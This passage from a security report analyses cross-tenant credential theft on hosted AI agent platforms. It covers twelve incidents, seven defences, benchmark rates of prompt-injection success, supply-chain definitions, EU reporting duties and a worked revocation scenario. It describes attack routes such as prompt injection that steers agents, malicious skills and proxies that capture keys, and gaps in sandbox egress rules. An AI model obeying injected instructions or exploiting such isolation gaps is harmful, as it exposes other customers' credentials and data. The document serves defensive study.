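| Vertex AI model upload | A storage bucket with a predictable name | The namespace for buckets | No | No | Theft | Yes | Demonstration |
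| Docker Sandboxes | An update to an approved kit | None between customers | No | No | Theft | No | Demonstration |
| AgentCore Code Interpreter | A crafted package name | None between customers | No, but it could help | No | Theft | No | Demonstration |
| Cline | Probably a GitHub issue | A cache, among Cline's own workflows | Probably | None reported | Theft | No | Attack |
| Salesloft Drift | Salesloft's GitHub account | Store of customers' tokens | None reported | None reported | Theft | Yes | Attack |
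| Context.ai and Vercel | Context.ai's cloud environment | Store of users' tokens, then of customers' secrets | None reported | None reported | Theft | Yes | Attack |

Seven of the twelve cases crossed from one customer to another, and of those, only the ChatGPT attack is known to have needed prompt injection. Nobody has reported a sandbox escape in any of them. In ten of the twelve, the attacker copied a credential, although the token from Dialogflow CX allowed very little.

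These cases don't show that prompt injection is rare, because they concern shared platforms, and researchers who study servers and permissions mostly find faults there. The Hacker News (2026) contrasts the Dialogflow flaw with several recent ones that worked by fooling a model. In ForcedLeak, Noma Security hid instructions in a Salesforce web form and used them to extract customer records. Microsoft researchers turned a prompt injection into code execution in Semantic Kernel, the company's framework for building agents.

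More commonly, in eight of the twelve cases, trusted software acted on something the attacker could write. Smithery's build process accepted a folder path, LangSmith's worker accepted a saved identity, and Docker's proxy accepted a new destination for a key. Each treated untrusted input as one of its own settings. The ChatGPT and Cline cases also belong in this group because prompt injection is the same mistake in a language model.

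The amount of harm depended largely on what the credential could do. Smithery needed its token only to upload images, but the token could also control running servers. Cline's token for publishing nightly test versions could also publish normal releases.

The Drift and Context.ai attacks fit this second pattern better than the first, because the attackers were already inside the suppliers' systems when they took the tokens. The Vertex AI model upload is also unusual, because the attacker and the victim didn't need to share a machine. They only needed to be subject to the same rule that every bucket name must be unique.

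### Partial matches for the complete attack

None of the twelve cases is an attack in which a flawed skill combined prompt injection, a sandbox escape and credential theft against other customers. Three findings come close, but each lacks at least one part.

The ChatGPT attack could start from a malicious skill (a custom GPT) and used prompt injection against another customer. It involved no escape and no stolen credential.

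The Hacker News (2025) describes AgentSmith, a flaw that Noma Security found in LangSmith's public library of prompts and agents. An attacker could publish an agent with a malicious proxy server already in its settings. If another user adopted the agent, the proxy could capture that user's API keys and prompts. A shared add-on could therefore expose other customers' credentials through a setting alone, without prompt injection or an escape. LangChain has fixed the flaw.

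The third case is from *How I Made an AI Steal Session Tokens for Me*, in which the researcher ferreiraklet combined a quirk in how a chatbot displayed its replies with an access-control flaw in a separate service. Users of other tenants had their session tokens stolen when they asked the chatbot an ordinary question. The researcher doesn't name the company, so nobody else can check the report.

The parts of the complete attack therefore exist separately, and someone could combine them. Attackers have had little reason to do so, because a single misplaced token gave them as much with fewer steps that could fail. Someone may also have carried out such an attack unnoticed, since the platforms' records were incomplete or misleading in the Dialogflow CX and LangSmith cases.

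### Seven defences applied to the cases

The next table shows how each of seven defences would have affected the attacks as researchers or criminals carried them out. "Stopped" means only that the known method would have failed, since an attacker who met the defence might have found another way. The table omits Writer because the published accounts don't explain how the token leaked.

| Defence | Would have stopped | Would have limited |
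| --- | --- | --- |
| One microVM per session | Dialogflow CX | None |
| No shared writable service | ChatGPT, Dialogflow CX, Cline | None |
| Credentials with narrow limits | Smithery, Docker, Vertex AI agents, Cline | AgentCore, Vertex AI model upload, Drift, Context.ai and Vercel |
| Identity check when issuing credentials | LangSmith | None |
| Outbound traffic denied by default | Docker, if the kit couldn't edit the list | Smithery, Dialogflow CX, Vertex AI model upload |
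| Review and pinning of skill versions | Docker | Smithery, Dialogflow CX, Vertex AI agents, harm to Cline's users |
| Untrusted text kept away from tools | ChatGPT, probably Cline | AgentCore |

Removing shared writable services, narrowing the scope of credentials, and checking identity when issuing them would together have stopped seven of the eleven cases and limited the other four. None of these three defences depends on a language model behaving as intended. The case results somewhat overstate their effectiveness, because it's easier to choose defences for attacks that have already happened.

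### One microVM per tenant or session

A microVM for each agent or session would have stopped the Dialogflow CX attack, because one agent's code could not have overwritten a file that the others used. One microVM per customer would not have helped, because all the chatbots in that attack belonged to the same customer.

Docker Sandboxes and AgentCore already used microVMs. In the ChatGPT and LangSmith attacks, the data travelled through services outside the sandbox.

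The poor result may partly reflect how well microVMs work. If breaking out is difficult, researchers will look for easier faults elsewhere and publish few escapes. Ordinary containers do fail. In April 2026, Docker fixed two flaws in its software for running AI models that let code in a container run on the host. In August 2025, it fixed another that let a malicious container start more containers and possibly reach the user's files, even with Docker's stricter isolation setting turned on. On a server with many tenants, flaws like these could expose every tenant.

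MicroVM products also have weak points, because each connection between the sandbox and the host is another place where the separation can fail. stack.watch lists 12 vulnerabilities in Docker Sandboxes for 2026, including faults in shared folders, in file copying, and in a relay that connects programs inside the sandbox to programs outside it. Users want these connections because an agent that can't access their files is much less useful.

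OWASP recommends isolating skills by default, so that running one directly on the host requires a deliberate choice. It also recommends running each skill in a separate process. This would isolate a bad skill from the rest of its own agent, which a microVM around the whole agent can't do.

A microVM's startup delay matters more for short jobs. If a microVM takes 200 milliseconds to start, a 50-millisecond calculation takes five times as long, but a five-minute session takes less than 0.1% longer. A provider can hide the delay by starting machines in advance, though it then pays for idle machines.

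### No shared writable service

Tenants can safely read the same copy of a software library if none of them can change it. Sharing becomes dangerous when one tenant can write something that another tenant's agent will read. Giving each tenant its own place to write would have closed the channel between ChatGPT accounts. A separate cache for Cline's release workflow would have kept out files saved by the workflow that anyone could start by opening an issue.

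GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) recommends that package services block every request except downloads from programs that install libraries, because those programs only need to download files. This rule would have stopped ChatGPT's containers from attaching properties to packages, which they didn't need to do.

The defence does nothing about shared components that attackers only read or use, such as Smithery's build machine.

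Separate storage can be expensive. If 1,000 tenants each keep a copy of the same 2 GB of libraries, the provider stores 2,000 GB instead of 2 GB. It can avoid most of this by keeping one shared, read-only copy and giving each tenant a small private area for anything new. The provider then has to decide what goes into the shared copy, and tenants who need a new library may have to wait for it to be added or download it to their private area.

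Agents also need to write to memory, so a platform can't make everything read-only. It has to keep each tenant's memory separate, including in searches.

### Credentials limited by user, destination and lifetime

Limits on a credential matter most after some other defence has failed. A token that worked only for the server being built would have been nearly useless to the researchers who attacked Smithery. A fixed list of allowed destinations would have kept Docker's proxy from sending a developer's key to a new server. Google's optional agent identity should have made the token stolen on Vertex AI useless elsewhere.

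0xn3va's *Chaining service key leakage and path confusion in LangSmith (Resolved)* describes an earlier flaw in which a leaked service key gave access across agent deployments. A key tied to one deployment would have limited the damage to that deployment.

Giving credentials a short lifetime helps less when an attacker can get new ones. LangSmith's service keys lasted only about five minutes, but an attacker could make the platform issue another. Drift stored its access tokens alongside refresh tokens, which can be used to get new access tokens.

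Restricting Drift's tokens to Drift's own IP addresses might have done more. Many of the attackers' requests came from other addresses, so this restriction would have blocked them. It would not have stopped an attacker sending requests from inside Drift's own cloud environment.

Varonis goes further and argues that environments that run customers' code should never be able to reach the metadata service. This would have kept the token out of the Dialogflow environment. But agents often need cloud access, so a platform that withholds the token has to provide that access another way, such as through a credential proxy.

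These limits require cooperation from outside services. If a service offers only one kind of API key, with full access and no expiry date, neither the platform nor its customer can restrict it. Tight limits also interrupt legitimate use. When a tool's maker moves it to a new address, the tool stops working until the user approves the change.

### Checking identity where the platform issues a credential

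Before issuing a credential, a platform must check who is asking and whether that person is entitled to it. Programmers sometimes forget the second check. GitLab's *GHSA-47wq-cj9q-wpmp* (2026) describes this mistake in Paperclip, the agent-management software mentioned earlier. Paperclip checked that a user had logged in but not that the user belonged to the company that owned the agent. Someone with a new account and no company could therefore create an API token for any agent in any company on the same installation.

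The resulting token was genuine, so later checks would have accepted it. The check therefore has to happen when the platform issues the token.

Token renewal is easy to overlook because it seems to continue an earlier login. According to GitLab, in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, a package service renewed tokens without checking their signatures, which let an agent turn its read-only token into an administrator token. LangSmith's renewal code had nearly the same flaw five months earlier.

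Checking identity takes little time, typically one more lookup or signature check. Finding every route by which the platform grants access is harder. LangSmith, for example, checked users' logins at its public entrance but also had an internal connection that skipped this check.

The defence can't detect an attacker who holds valid credentials. It wouldn't have blocked the Drift attackers' requests to Salesforce, because they used tokens properly issued to Drift. It also wouldn't have helped in the ChatGPT attack, where the platform correctly identified the victim but the model did what the attacker wanted.

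### Outbound traffic denied by default

An outbound allowlist lets code in a sandbox contact only approved servers. This makes stolen data harder to send out and would have hampered the Dialogflow CX attack, in which the altered file sent conversations to an outside server.

At Smithery, the rule would have blocked the researchers' direct route but might not have stopped the attack. Their build copied the secret file into the image for their own hosted server, so they could probably have left the file there and retrieved it from the running server.

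The ChatGPT and Vertex AI agent attacks didn't need to contact an outside server. In the Docker case, the list would have helped only if the developer, rather than the kit's author, had controlled it.

Lists often have gaps. The March finding about ChatGPT, which isn't in the tables, depended on name lookups that the network block didn't cover. Docker Sandboxes had the same fault, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), published in June. Docker applied its list to web traffic but let the sandbox look up any name. According to stack.watch, Docker's block on ICMP, a protocol for network tests and error messages, also disappeared when Docker's background program restarted. Someone who tested the rule only on a new sandbox wouldn't have noticed.

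GitLab points out that if an attacker takes over a permitted service, the code in the sandbox can reach whatever that service can reach. It recommends letting the package service connect only to the public registries it needs, and treating any internal service that untrusted code can contact as though it were exposed to the open internet.

GitLab also suggests watching for unusual traffic. Installing libraries produces short connections and small downloads, so a connection that stays open or sends out a lot of data deserves attention. This check would be less reliable for an agent whose work varies from hour to hour.

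Denying traffic by default suits an agent that analyses spreadsheets much better than a research agent, because nobody can list in advance all the websites a research agent will need.

### Review and pinning of skill versions

Reviewing a skill means examining it before anyone installs it. Pinning keeps users on the exact version they approved until someone accepts a new one. Pinning would have stopped the attack on Docker's kits, which relied on an unapproved update. Developers who waited a day before accepting new versions of Cline would also have avoided the unauthorised release, because Cline replaced it after about eight hours. However, waiting would also delay urgent security fixes by a day.

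Pinning does not protect against a skill that was malicious from the start, and the scanner tests showed that review either misses many of those skills or flags many harmless ones. The number of users at risk can be very large. Li and colleagues mention a July 2026 campaign that collected cloud credentials and the keys developers use to log in to servers, and that reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it.

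Approving a skill often gives it too many permissions. Li and colleagues report that in December 2025, researchers ran live ransomware through an altered skill. Once a user had approved the skill, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without further approval. Pinning such a skill to one version would not make it less dangerous.

Li and colleagues trace part of this to the skill format, which doesn't require a binding declaration of the access a skill needs. A platform may confine the skill to a sandbox, but neither the user nor a scanner can tell whether the limits are right. If a skill declared that it needed one calendar and no internet access, the platform could enforce those limits.

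OpenAI's ChatGPT Plugins (2023 to 2024) came closer to this. A plugin had to list its actions in advance, its code ran on its maker's servers, and OpenAI reviewed it before publication. Few developers and users adopted plugins, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the programming ability needed to write one and partly to the narrow range of tasks a plugin could perform. Skills are popular because they removed those limits, so restoring them would make the format less appealing.

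Pinning also has to cover which skill the agent loads. OWASP warns that in OpenClaw, a skill in the project's folder takes precedence over a built-in one and becomes active at once. An attacker who can add a file to that folder could override a reviewed skill without changing it. OWASP recommends that the user confirm each override.

### Keeping untrusted text away from tools

An agent is easiest to misuse when the same model reads a stranger's text and controls powerful tools. A model without tools can instead read the text and fill in a fixed form, which another model or an ordinary program acts on without seeing the original text. An issue title on GitHub could then change the label an agent chooses but couldn't make it run a command.

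This defence would have stopped the ChatGPT attacks and probably the one on Cline. It would not have helped in cases like LangSmith, where nobody deceived a model.

Without such a separation, a platform's protection depends on its model and its other safeguards. Niu and colleagues tested both with SafeClawArena, a set of 406 attacks covering harmful skills, memory tampering, leaks through outgoing messages, and prompt injection. They put marked fake credentials in each agent's workspace and checked nine kinds of output for them. The attack success rate ranged from 20% to 70% across 15 combinations of model and platform.

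SeClaw, a version of the OpenClaw agent with added defences, reduced the success rate of attacks against GPT-5.4 from 70% to 22%. Part of the improvement came from removing features, such as the ability to load the plugins that come with some skills. Attacks against Claude Opus 4.6 already succeeded about 22% of the time on every platform, and the added defences made almost no difference. Gemini 3 Flash improved only slightly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse against prompt injection and memory attacks.

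A provider therefore can't assume that a defence which works with one model will work with another. Other models may do better or worse. These rates also combine four kinds of attack, so 22% isn't the success rate of prompt injection alone.

Even a low attack success rate is not enough to keep tenants separate. If an attacker tried ten different attacks and each had an independent 22% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 92% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because an agent that resists one trick may resist similar ones, but an attacker can keep trying until something works. eSecurity Planet reported that OpenAI doesn't expect a complete solution to prompt injection.

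It's safer to limit what a deceived agent can do. The remedy Baig and colleagues tested does this by removing the tenant's name from the agent's requests, as long as the agent can't change the setting that replaces the name.

Strict separation makes an agent less useful. The agent in the opening example has to read a customer's email and open a ticket based on it. A fixed form works for that, but it wouldn't work if the user asked the agent to do whatever the email requires. Asking for the user's permission before each sensitive action lets the agent do more, but people may stop reading the prompts.

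### The case for and against shared hosting

Many of these failures come from shared components, which is a reason for companies to consider running agents on their own servers. The best argument for using a shared service instead is that the provider can repair flaws quickly for everyone. Miggo, a security company that found a way to take over accounts on LangSmith, notes that LangChain protected every user at once by fixing its own service. If each customer had run its own copy of the software, each would have remained vulnerable until it installed the fix. LangChain also fixed the Agent Builder flaw within hours, and Smithery completed its repair two days after the report.

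Companies that run their own agents often leave them poorly protected. OWASP cites a February 2026 count of more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, and says the software had no firewall, login or process isolation by default. OpenClaw can run skills in a container, but most users never set this up.

Self-hosting doesn't remove the need to separate users, either. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-44504* describes a flaw in Aegra, a self-hosted replacement for LangSmith's hosting service. Any logged-in user who knew the ID of another user's conversation could read it, add messages to it and run an agent on it. Companies running Aegra have to install version 0.9.7 to get the fix.

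A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much the speed of repair can matter. Suppose a flaw affects 1,000 companies and the developer produces a fix two days after learning of it. On a shared platform, the companies are exposed for a total of 2,000 company-days after the report. If they run their own copies and take another 30 days on average to update, the total is 32,000. Neither total includes the time before anyone reported the flaw.

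The advantage disappears if the provider is slow. Google took about seven months to fully resolve the Dialogflow CX flaw. For 1,000 companies, that would be roughly 210,000 company-days. Customers couldn't fix the environment themselves, and they had no particular reason to stop using code blocks until Google or Varonis told them about the flaw.

Company-days also don't measure how many companies a single break-in exposes. An attacker who breaks into a shared platform may reach all 1,000 companies at once, as GitGuardian warns in its account of Smithery, but would have to break into 1,000 private installations one by one. Automated scanning can make that easy when the installations all have the same flaw, though differences in passwords, networks and versions will usually protect some of them.

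A company can have central patching without letting the provider hold all its credentials. AgentCore works this way, since each customer owns the role that its agents use. If the customer keeps the role narrow, a thief who steals the role's credentials can reach only the services that customer has permitted, not other customers' services. The customer must then set the permissions correctly, which many would rather leave to the provider.

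## Why these failures are also supply-chain incidents, and what the response requires

When an attacker uses a shared runtime to take another tenant's credentials, the attack is a security breach if it violates the confidentiality or integrity of the victim's data. It is also a supply-chain incident if the harm reached the victim through a supplier it trusted.

A tenant can review all its own skills and still lose credentials through a skill that another tenant installed, because the provider decides what tenants on its platform share. Chen and colleagues consider a skill's automatic access to its host's credentials a supply-chain concern as well as a local one, because skills come from public repositories that rarely check how skills handle credentials.

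### Standard definitions

The US standards agency NIST's glossary entry *Privacy Breach* defines a breach as occurring when an unauthorised person accesses or "potentially accesses" data, or when an authorised user accesses data for an unauthorised purpose. The second part fits borrowed authority, where the agent is the authorised user. The storage-industry association SNIA reproduces a definition from the ISO/IEC 27040 standard that also covers destroying or altering data, so an attacker who makes an agent delete records has caused a breach without reading anything.

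Definitions of a supply-chain attack differ. CISA (2021) describes the software version, in which an attacker breaks into a vendor's network and adds malicious code to a product before the vendor sends it to customers. NIST's definition covers any incident in which an adversary exploits vulnerabilities in the network that supplies the target's products or services, including outside service providers. ENISA (2021), the EU's cybersecurity agency, requires at least two attacks, one on a supplier and another that uses the supplier to reach a customer's assets.

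| Case | Breach (NIST) | Supply-chain attack (CISA) | Supply-chain attack (NIST) | Supply-chain attack (ENISA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salesloft Drift | Yes | No, nobody reported altered software | Yes | Yes |
| Context.ai and Vercel | Yes | No, nobody reported altered software | Yes | Yes |
| Cline | Yes, of Cline's publishing token | Nearly; the added program was legitimate | Yes | Probably |
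| Smithery | Arguably, since the researchers could have read users' keys | No | No, there was no adversary | No, nobody is known to have used the flaw in an attack |
| LangSmith Agent Builder | No, the victim was a test account | No | No, there was no adversary | No, for the same reason as Smithery |

The two large thefts are therefore supply-chain attacks under the NIST and ENISA definitions but not under CISA's. CISA's narrower definition fits compromised software updates, while Drift's customers lost data because they had connected a hosted service to their accounts. CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for the EU's institutions, predicts in its *Threat Landscape Report 2025* that supply-chain attacks will spread beyond code libraries to the connections between hosted services.

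The demonstrations revealed supply-chain risks, but they were not supply-chain incidents by ENISA's criteria, which exclude flaws that nobody has used in an attack. NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management* counts poor quality as a threat even when no adversary is involved. Cybersecurity Dive reports that NIST's list of supply-chain risks includes software delivered with vulnerabilities and networks shared with partners.

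ENISA's rule also excludes many malicious skills. In 2020 and 2021, attackers uploaded harmful packages to public registries under names they chose. ENISA did not count these as supply-chain attacks because nobody had compromised an existing package or the registry. By the same reasoning, a fake skill on ClawHub would not count, but a malicious update from an honest author's hijacked account would.

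### The objection that these are ordinary cloud bugs

A sceptic could call most of the cross-tenant cases ordinary isolation bugs. LangSmith's worker accepted a false identity and ChatGPT's containers could write to a shared service, which are mistakes any cloud company can make. Almost every company keeps data on someone else's servers, so the term "supply-chain incident" would mean very little if it covered every breach at a hosting company. ENISA also warns that misclassifying incidents leads to wrong conclusions about trends.

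The objection is right in some cases, such as when a flaw lets one tenant read another's chats and the chats contain no secrets. The harm then stays on the platform, and the victim mainly needs to know what the other tenant could read, so calling this a supply-chain incident would add little.

If the same flaw exposes the victim's key to a payroll service, the attacker can log in to that service as the victim, even if the payroll company has no connection to the platform. The victim's trust in the platform has then enabled a further attack on a different system, which fits ENISA's definition. Borrowed authority can have the same effect, as with Slack in the LangSmith case. The supply-chain label is therefore most useful when harm can spread from the platform to the victim's other systems.

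Whether a flaw counts as a supply-chain incident can also depend on how a customer uses the platform. The Dialogflow CX flaw stayed inside one customer's project, but an agency that kept 12 clients' chatbots in that project would have been a supplier to each of them.

### Who knows, who has the logs and who can revoke

In an ordinary breach, the company that lost the data can usually investigate its own systems and change its own passwords. In a cross-tenant leak, one organisation can investigate the systems and a different one can change the passwords.

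| | Learns of the flaw | Has records of | Can revoke |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider | Often first, from a researcher or its own monitoring | Sessions, installed skills and credentials issued | Its own tokens and often the OAuth connections it holds |
| Skill's author | When someone reports it | Changes to the skill | Usually only the author's own credentials |
| Affected tenant | When the provider or an outside service tells it | Its own users' requests | Its API keys and the connections it approved |
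| Outside service | When someone tells it, or it notices unusual use | Requests made with the credential | Any credential it issued |

The records of an incident are split between the provider and the outside service. The provider may know that an attacker could read a key but not whether anyone used it. Any use would appear in the outside service's records, though that service may have no reason to suspect theft. An investigator has to compare both sets of records, and the tenant is often the only party entitled to ask for both.

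Suppliers are often poor sources of information about their own breaches. In 66% of the 24 supply-chain attacks ENISA studied, the supplier didn't know how the attackers got in or didn't disclose it. By contrast, fewer than 9% of the affected customers couldn't explain how the attack reached them. The sample is small and dates from 2020 and 2021, but Salesloft still hasn't explained how attackers entered its GitHub account.

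The provider has to warn the tenants whose credentials were exposed, and they may have to warn their own customers, as Vercel did. It also has to tell the skill's author and the marketplace, because the same skill may be running on other platforms, whose users could remain exposed even after the provider repairs its own systems.

Customers can settle some of this in advance in their contracts. ENISA recommends that these contracts require suppliers to share information, allow audits and report incidents. For a shared runtime, a tenant could ask how long the provider keeps its records of issued credentials and how soon it will hand over those records after an incident.

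### What component lists and CVE numbers miss

A company can prepare for supply-chain incidents by keeping a software bill of materials, which lists the components in its software. When someone finds a flaw in a library, the company checks whether the library is on the list. ENISA notes that a supply chain may be partly or completely hidden from the end user, and other tenants' skills are an extreme example. On the shared worker described earlier, with 40 tenants and 200 skills, a complete list of one tenant's skills contains only five, but the other 195 could still affect that tenant if the worker doesn't isolate its tenants.

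The provider can keep a list of all 200, but other tenants might object if it published the list, because that would reveal what they use. The provider could instead tell a tenant whether a named skill has run on the same worker, and when. Even this would have missed most of the cross-tenant flaws, because a component list doesn't include settings or permissions. Smithery's build process accepted a bad folder path, and ChatGPT's package credential had an unnecessary permission.

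CVE numbers, the public identifiers for individual flaws, have a similar gap. They are most useful for software that customers install, because they can compare the affected versions with their own. Flaws in AWS's development kit for AgentCore, in Docker Sandboxes and in the self-hosted program Aegra all have CVE numbers. The Firecracker bug that did not affect AWS's own services also has one, because other companies run Firecracker.

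A hosted service usually has one current version, which the provider repairs for everyone. Customers have nothing to update, so companies that assign CVE numbers long treated flaws in hosted services as outside the CVE system. GitGuardian gives no CVE number for the Smithery flaw. Since 2024, however, both Microsoft and Google have assigned numbers to some critical flaws in their cloud services even when customers don't have to act. The flaw in Google's Vertex AI Experiments has a number, for example. Whether a hosted flaw gets one depends partly on the provider's policy, so a missing number is a poor guide to how serious the flaw was.

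Security teams that rely on automatic CVE alerts may never hear about a flaw that has no CVE number. Even when a flaw has one, a tenant can't tell from it whether its own credentials could have been accessed, so the tenant also needs a notice from the provider that gives the dates of the exposure and lists the credentials involved.

### Legal duties in the European Union

Three EU laws are the most relevant to these incidents. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, the NIS2 directive covers the security of important services, and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers products that contain software.

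| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadlines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | The provider to its tenants, and each tenant to its data-protection authority | A breach of personal data; the tenant need not report if a risk to people is unlikely | Provider: without undue delay. Tenant: 72 hours after becoming aware |
| NIS2 | The provider, if the law covers it | A significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later |
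| CRA | The maker of an affected product | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, then a final report |

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A company that uses a hosted agent is usually the controller, and the provider is its processor. The provider must then tell the company about the breach, and the company decides whether to notify the data protection authority. If the risk to individuals is high, the company generally has to tell them too. For consumer accounts, the provider is usually the controller.

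A stolen API key may give access to a database of personal data, even if the key itself isn't personal data. The tenant therefore has to judge the risk by what the credential could access, which the provider often doesn't know.

The 72-hour deadline may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending it to 96 hours and requiring reports to authorities only when the risk is high, according to Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus*. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the EU's member states supported both changes on 21 October 2026. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, which had not yet agreed on its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until a final text takes effect, the 72-hour limit and the lower reporting threshold still apply.

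NIS2 is a more natural fit for a hosted runtime. It covers businesses such as cloud computing and managed service providers, but generally only if they are medium-sized or larger. A small start-up that hosts agents may therefore fall outside it. Each country implements the directive through its own laws, so the details vary. The Commission also wanted a single EU portal for reports under the GDPR, NIS2 and other laws, according to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*. Member states prefer a separate entry point in each country.

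The CRA's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements will apply from 11 December 2027. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* notes that the duties cover products already on the market, and that manufacturers must inform affected users as well as the authorities. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, and within one month for a severe incident.

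Most hosted runtimes are probably outside this law. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's July guidance, explains that a product must reach users in a form they can run themselves, which usually excludes software that runs only on the provider's servers. An exception covers remote processing that the maker designed, or had designed, and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. If a provider also offers a downloadable app that depends on its agent servers, those servers may count as part of the product. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) advises companies to assess each remote component, and notes that NIS2 and DORA, a law for the financial sector, already address the hosted services the CRA leaves out.

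Docker Sandboxes runs on the developer's own computer, so it looks much more like a product under the CRA. But according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, a maker has to report a vulnerability only if there is reliable evidence that someone exploited it without permission. Docker would therefore not have had to report the key-redirection flaw merely because researchers had demonstrated it.

A severe incident can be reportable even if the product itself has no flaw. Mondaq's example is an attacker who takes over the channel a maker uses to release security updates. An unauthorised release like Cline's would come close to this, but the duty to report would also depend on whether the program is on the market in the legal sense. Free open-source software generally isn't, although Orrick lists exceptions, such as software that its maker uses to earn money from other products. Many skills are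 also free, so their authors may have no duty to report. Organisations that formally support open-source projects will have to report from 11 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

The reporting clock starts when a maker becomes aware of a reportable event, which may be later than the first alarm. According to Mondaq, a maker becomes aware once it is reasonably certain that the event has occurred, and it must make any initial assessment as soon as possible. Orrick adds that the Commission bases this on existing guidance for NIS2 and the GDPR, so a company can use much the same test under all three laws.

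### A response with 1,200 credentials

The figures in this example are invented. A provider runs agents for 300 tenants, each of which has stored two OAuth connections and two API keys. For nine days, a flaw in one tenant's skill let an attacker run code in a worker that could read every tenant's credentials. The provider confirms this at 9 a.m. on a Monday and must trace, revoke and reissue all 1,200 credentials.

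1. Stop the access. The provider disables the skill and isolates the worker, but saves its memory, files and logs before shutting it down. A platform that automatically destroys old sandboxes could otherwise delete the evidence.
2. List what was exposed. For each of the 1,200 credentials, the provider records the owner, the outside service, the permissions and who can cancel it.
3. Warn the tenants. By 3 p.m., each tenant has a list of its four credentials and the dates of the exposure.
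4. Revoke the old credentials. The provider cancels the 600 OAuth connections, including the refresh tokens, and the tenants cancel their 600 API keys.
5. Repair the platform. The provider fixes the skill's route to other tenants' credentials and tests the repair.
6. Reissue. Tenants approve new OAuth connections and create new keys.
7. Look for misuse. The provider, the tenants and the outside services compare their records for the nine days.

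Reissuing keys has to wait for the repair. If the attacker still had access when tenants put new keys into the same worker on Monday afternoon, the attacker could copy all 1,200 again. But the agents can't use the affected services between steps 4 and 6, so there is pressure to rush. Some outside services let a customer keep an old key alongside a new one, which avoids an interruption but leaves the stolen key working until the customer cancels it.

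The API keys will take longest to cancel. Suppose 210 of the 300 tenants cancel both of their keys within a day. The other 90 still have 180 working keys that the attacker may hold. If the provider persuades outside services to cancel 120 of these, 60 remain, and someone has to contact their owners individually.

Tracing also takes too long for the provider to finish it before warning tenants. At ten minutes per credential, checking all 1,200 for misuse would take 200 working hours, or two and a half days for a team of ten. If the provider waited, the stolen API keys would keep working throughout that time.

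If NIS2 covers the provider and the incident is significant, the provider must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. Each tenant that first learns of the breach at 3 p.m. on Monday has until 3 p.m. on Thursday to make any report required by the GDPR. Suppose the exposed credentials create a high risk to individuals for 60 tenants, a lower but real risk for 180, and hardly any risk for the other 60. One flaw would then require 240 tenant reports under the present rule and 60 under the proposed one.

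### Actions that new keys don't undo

Suppose the attacker also gave instructions to some tenants' agents during the nine days. Replacing a key prevents further use of the old one, but it doesn't recall an email the agent sent, restore a deleted record or make a published file private. If the attacker never saw any credentials and worked only through the agents, replacing all 1,200 would achieve little unless the provider also cut off the attacker's access to the agents. Replacing them would still be safer, because the provider may not be able to tell at first whether the attacker copied any.

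An attacker may also use an agent to set up new access by adding an administrator, creating another API key or setting a mailbox to forward its messages. These changes can remain in place after the tenant revokes the original credential, and they won't be on the list of 1,200. Tenants therefore have to check each account for new users, keys and forwarding rules as well as replace the exposed credentials.

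Finding the harmful actions can be a much larger job than replacing the keys. If each of the 300 tenants' agents made 50 changes a day in outside systems, there would be 135,000 changes to examine after nine days. If reliable records link changes to the user requests behind them, a program could pick out the changes with no matching request. If those were 0.2% of the total, people would have 270 to review. The program would miss changes recorded under a false identity, as in the LangSmith attack.

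Tenants then have to reverse the changes one by one, starting with those that can spread. If an agent altered a tenant's source code, the tenant may already have shipped the altered version to its own customers. As their supplier, the tenant would then have to withdraw the release and warn them.
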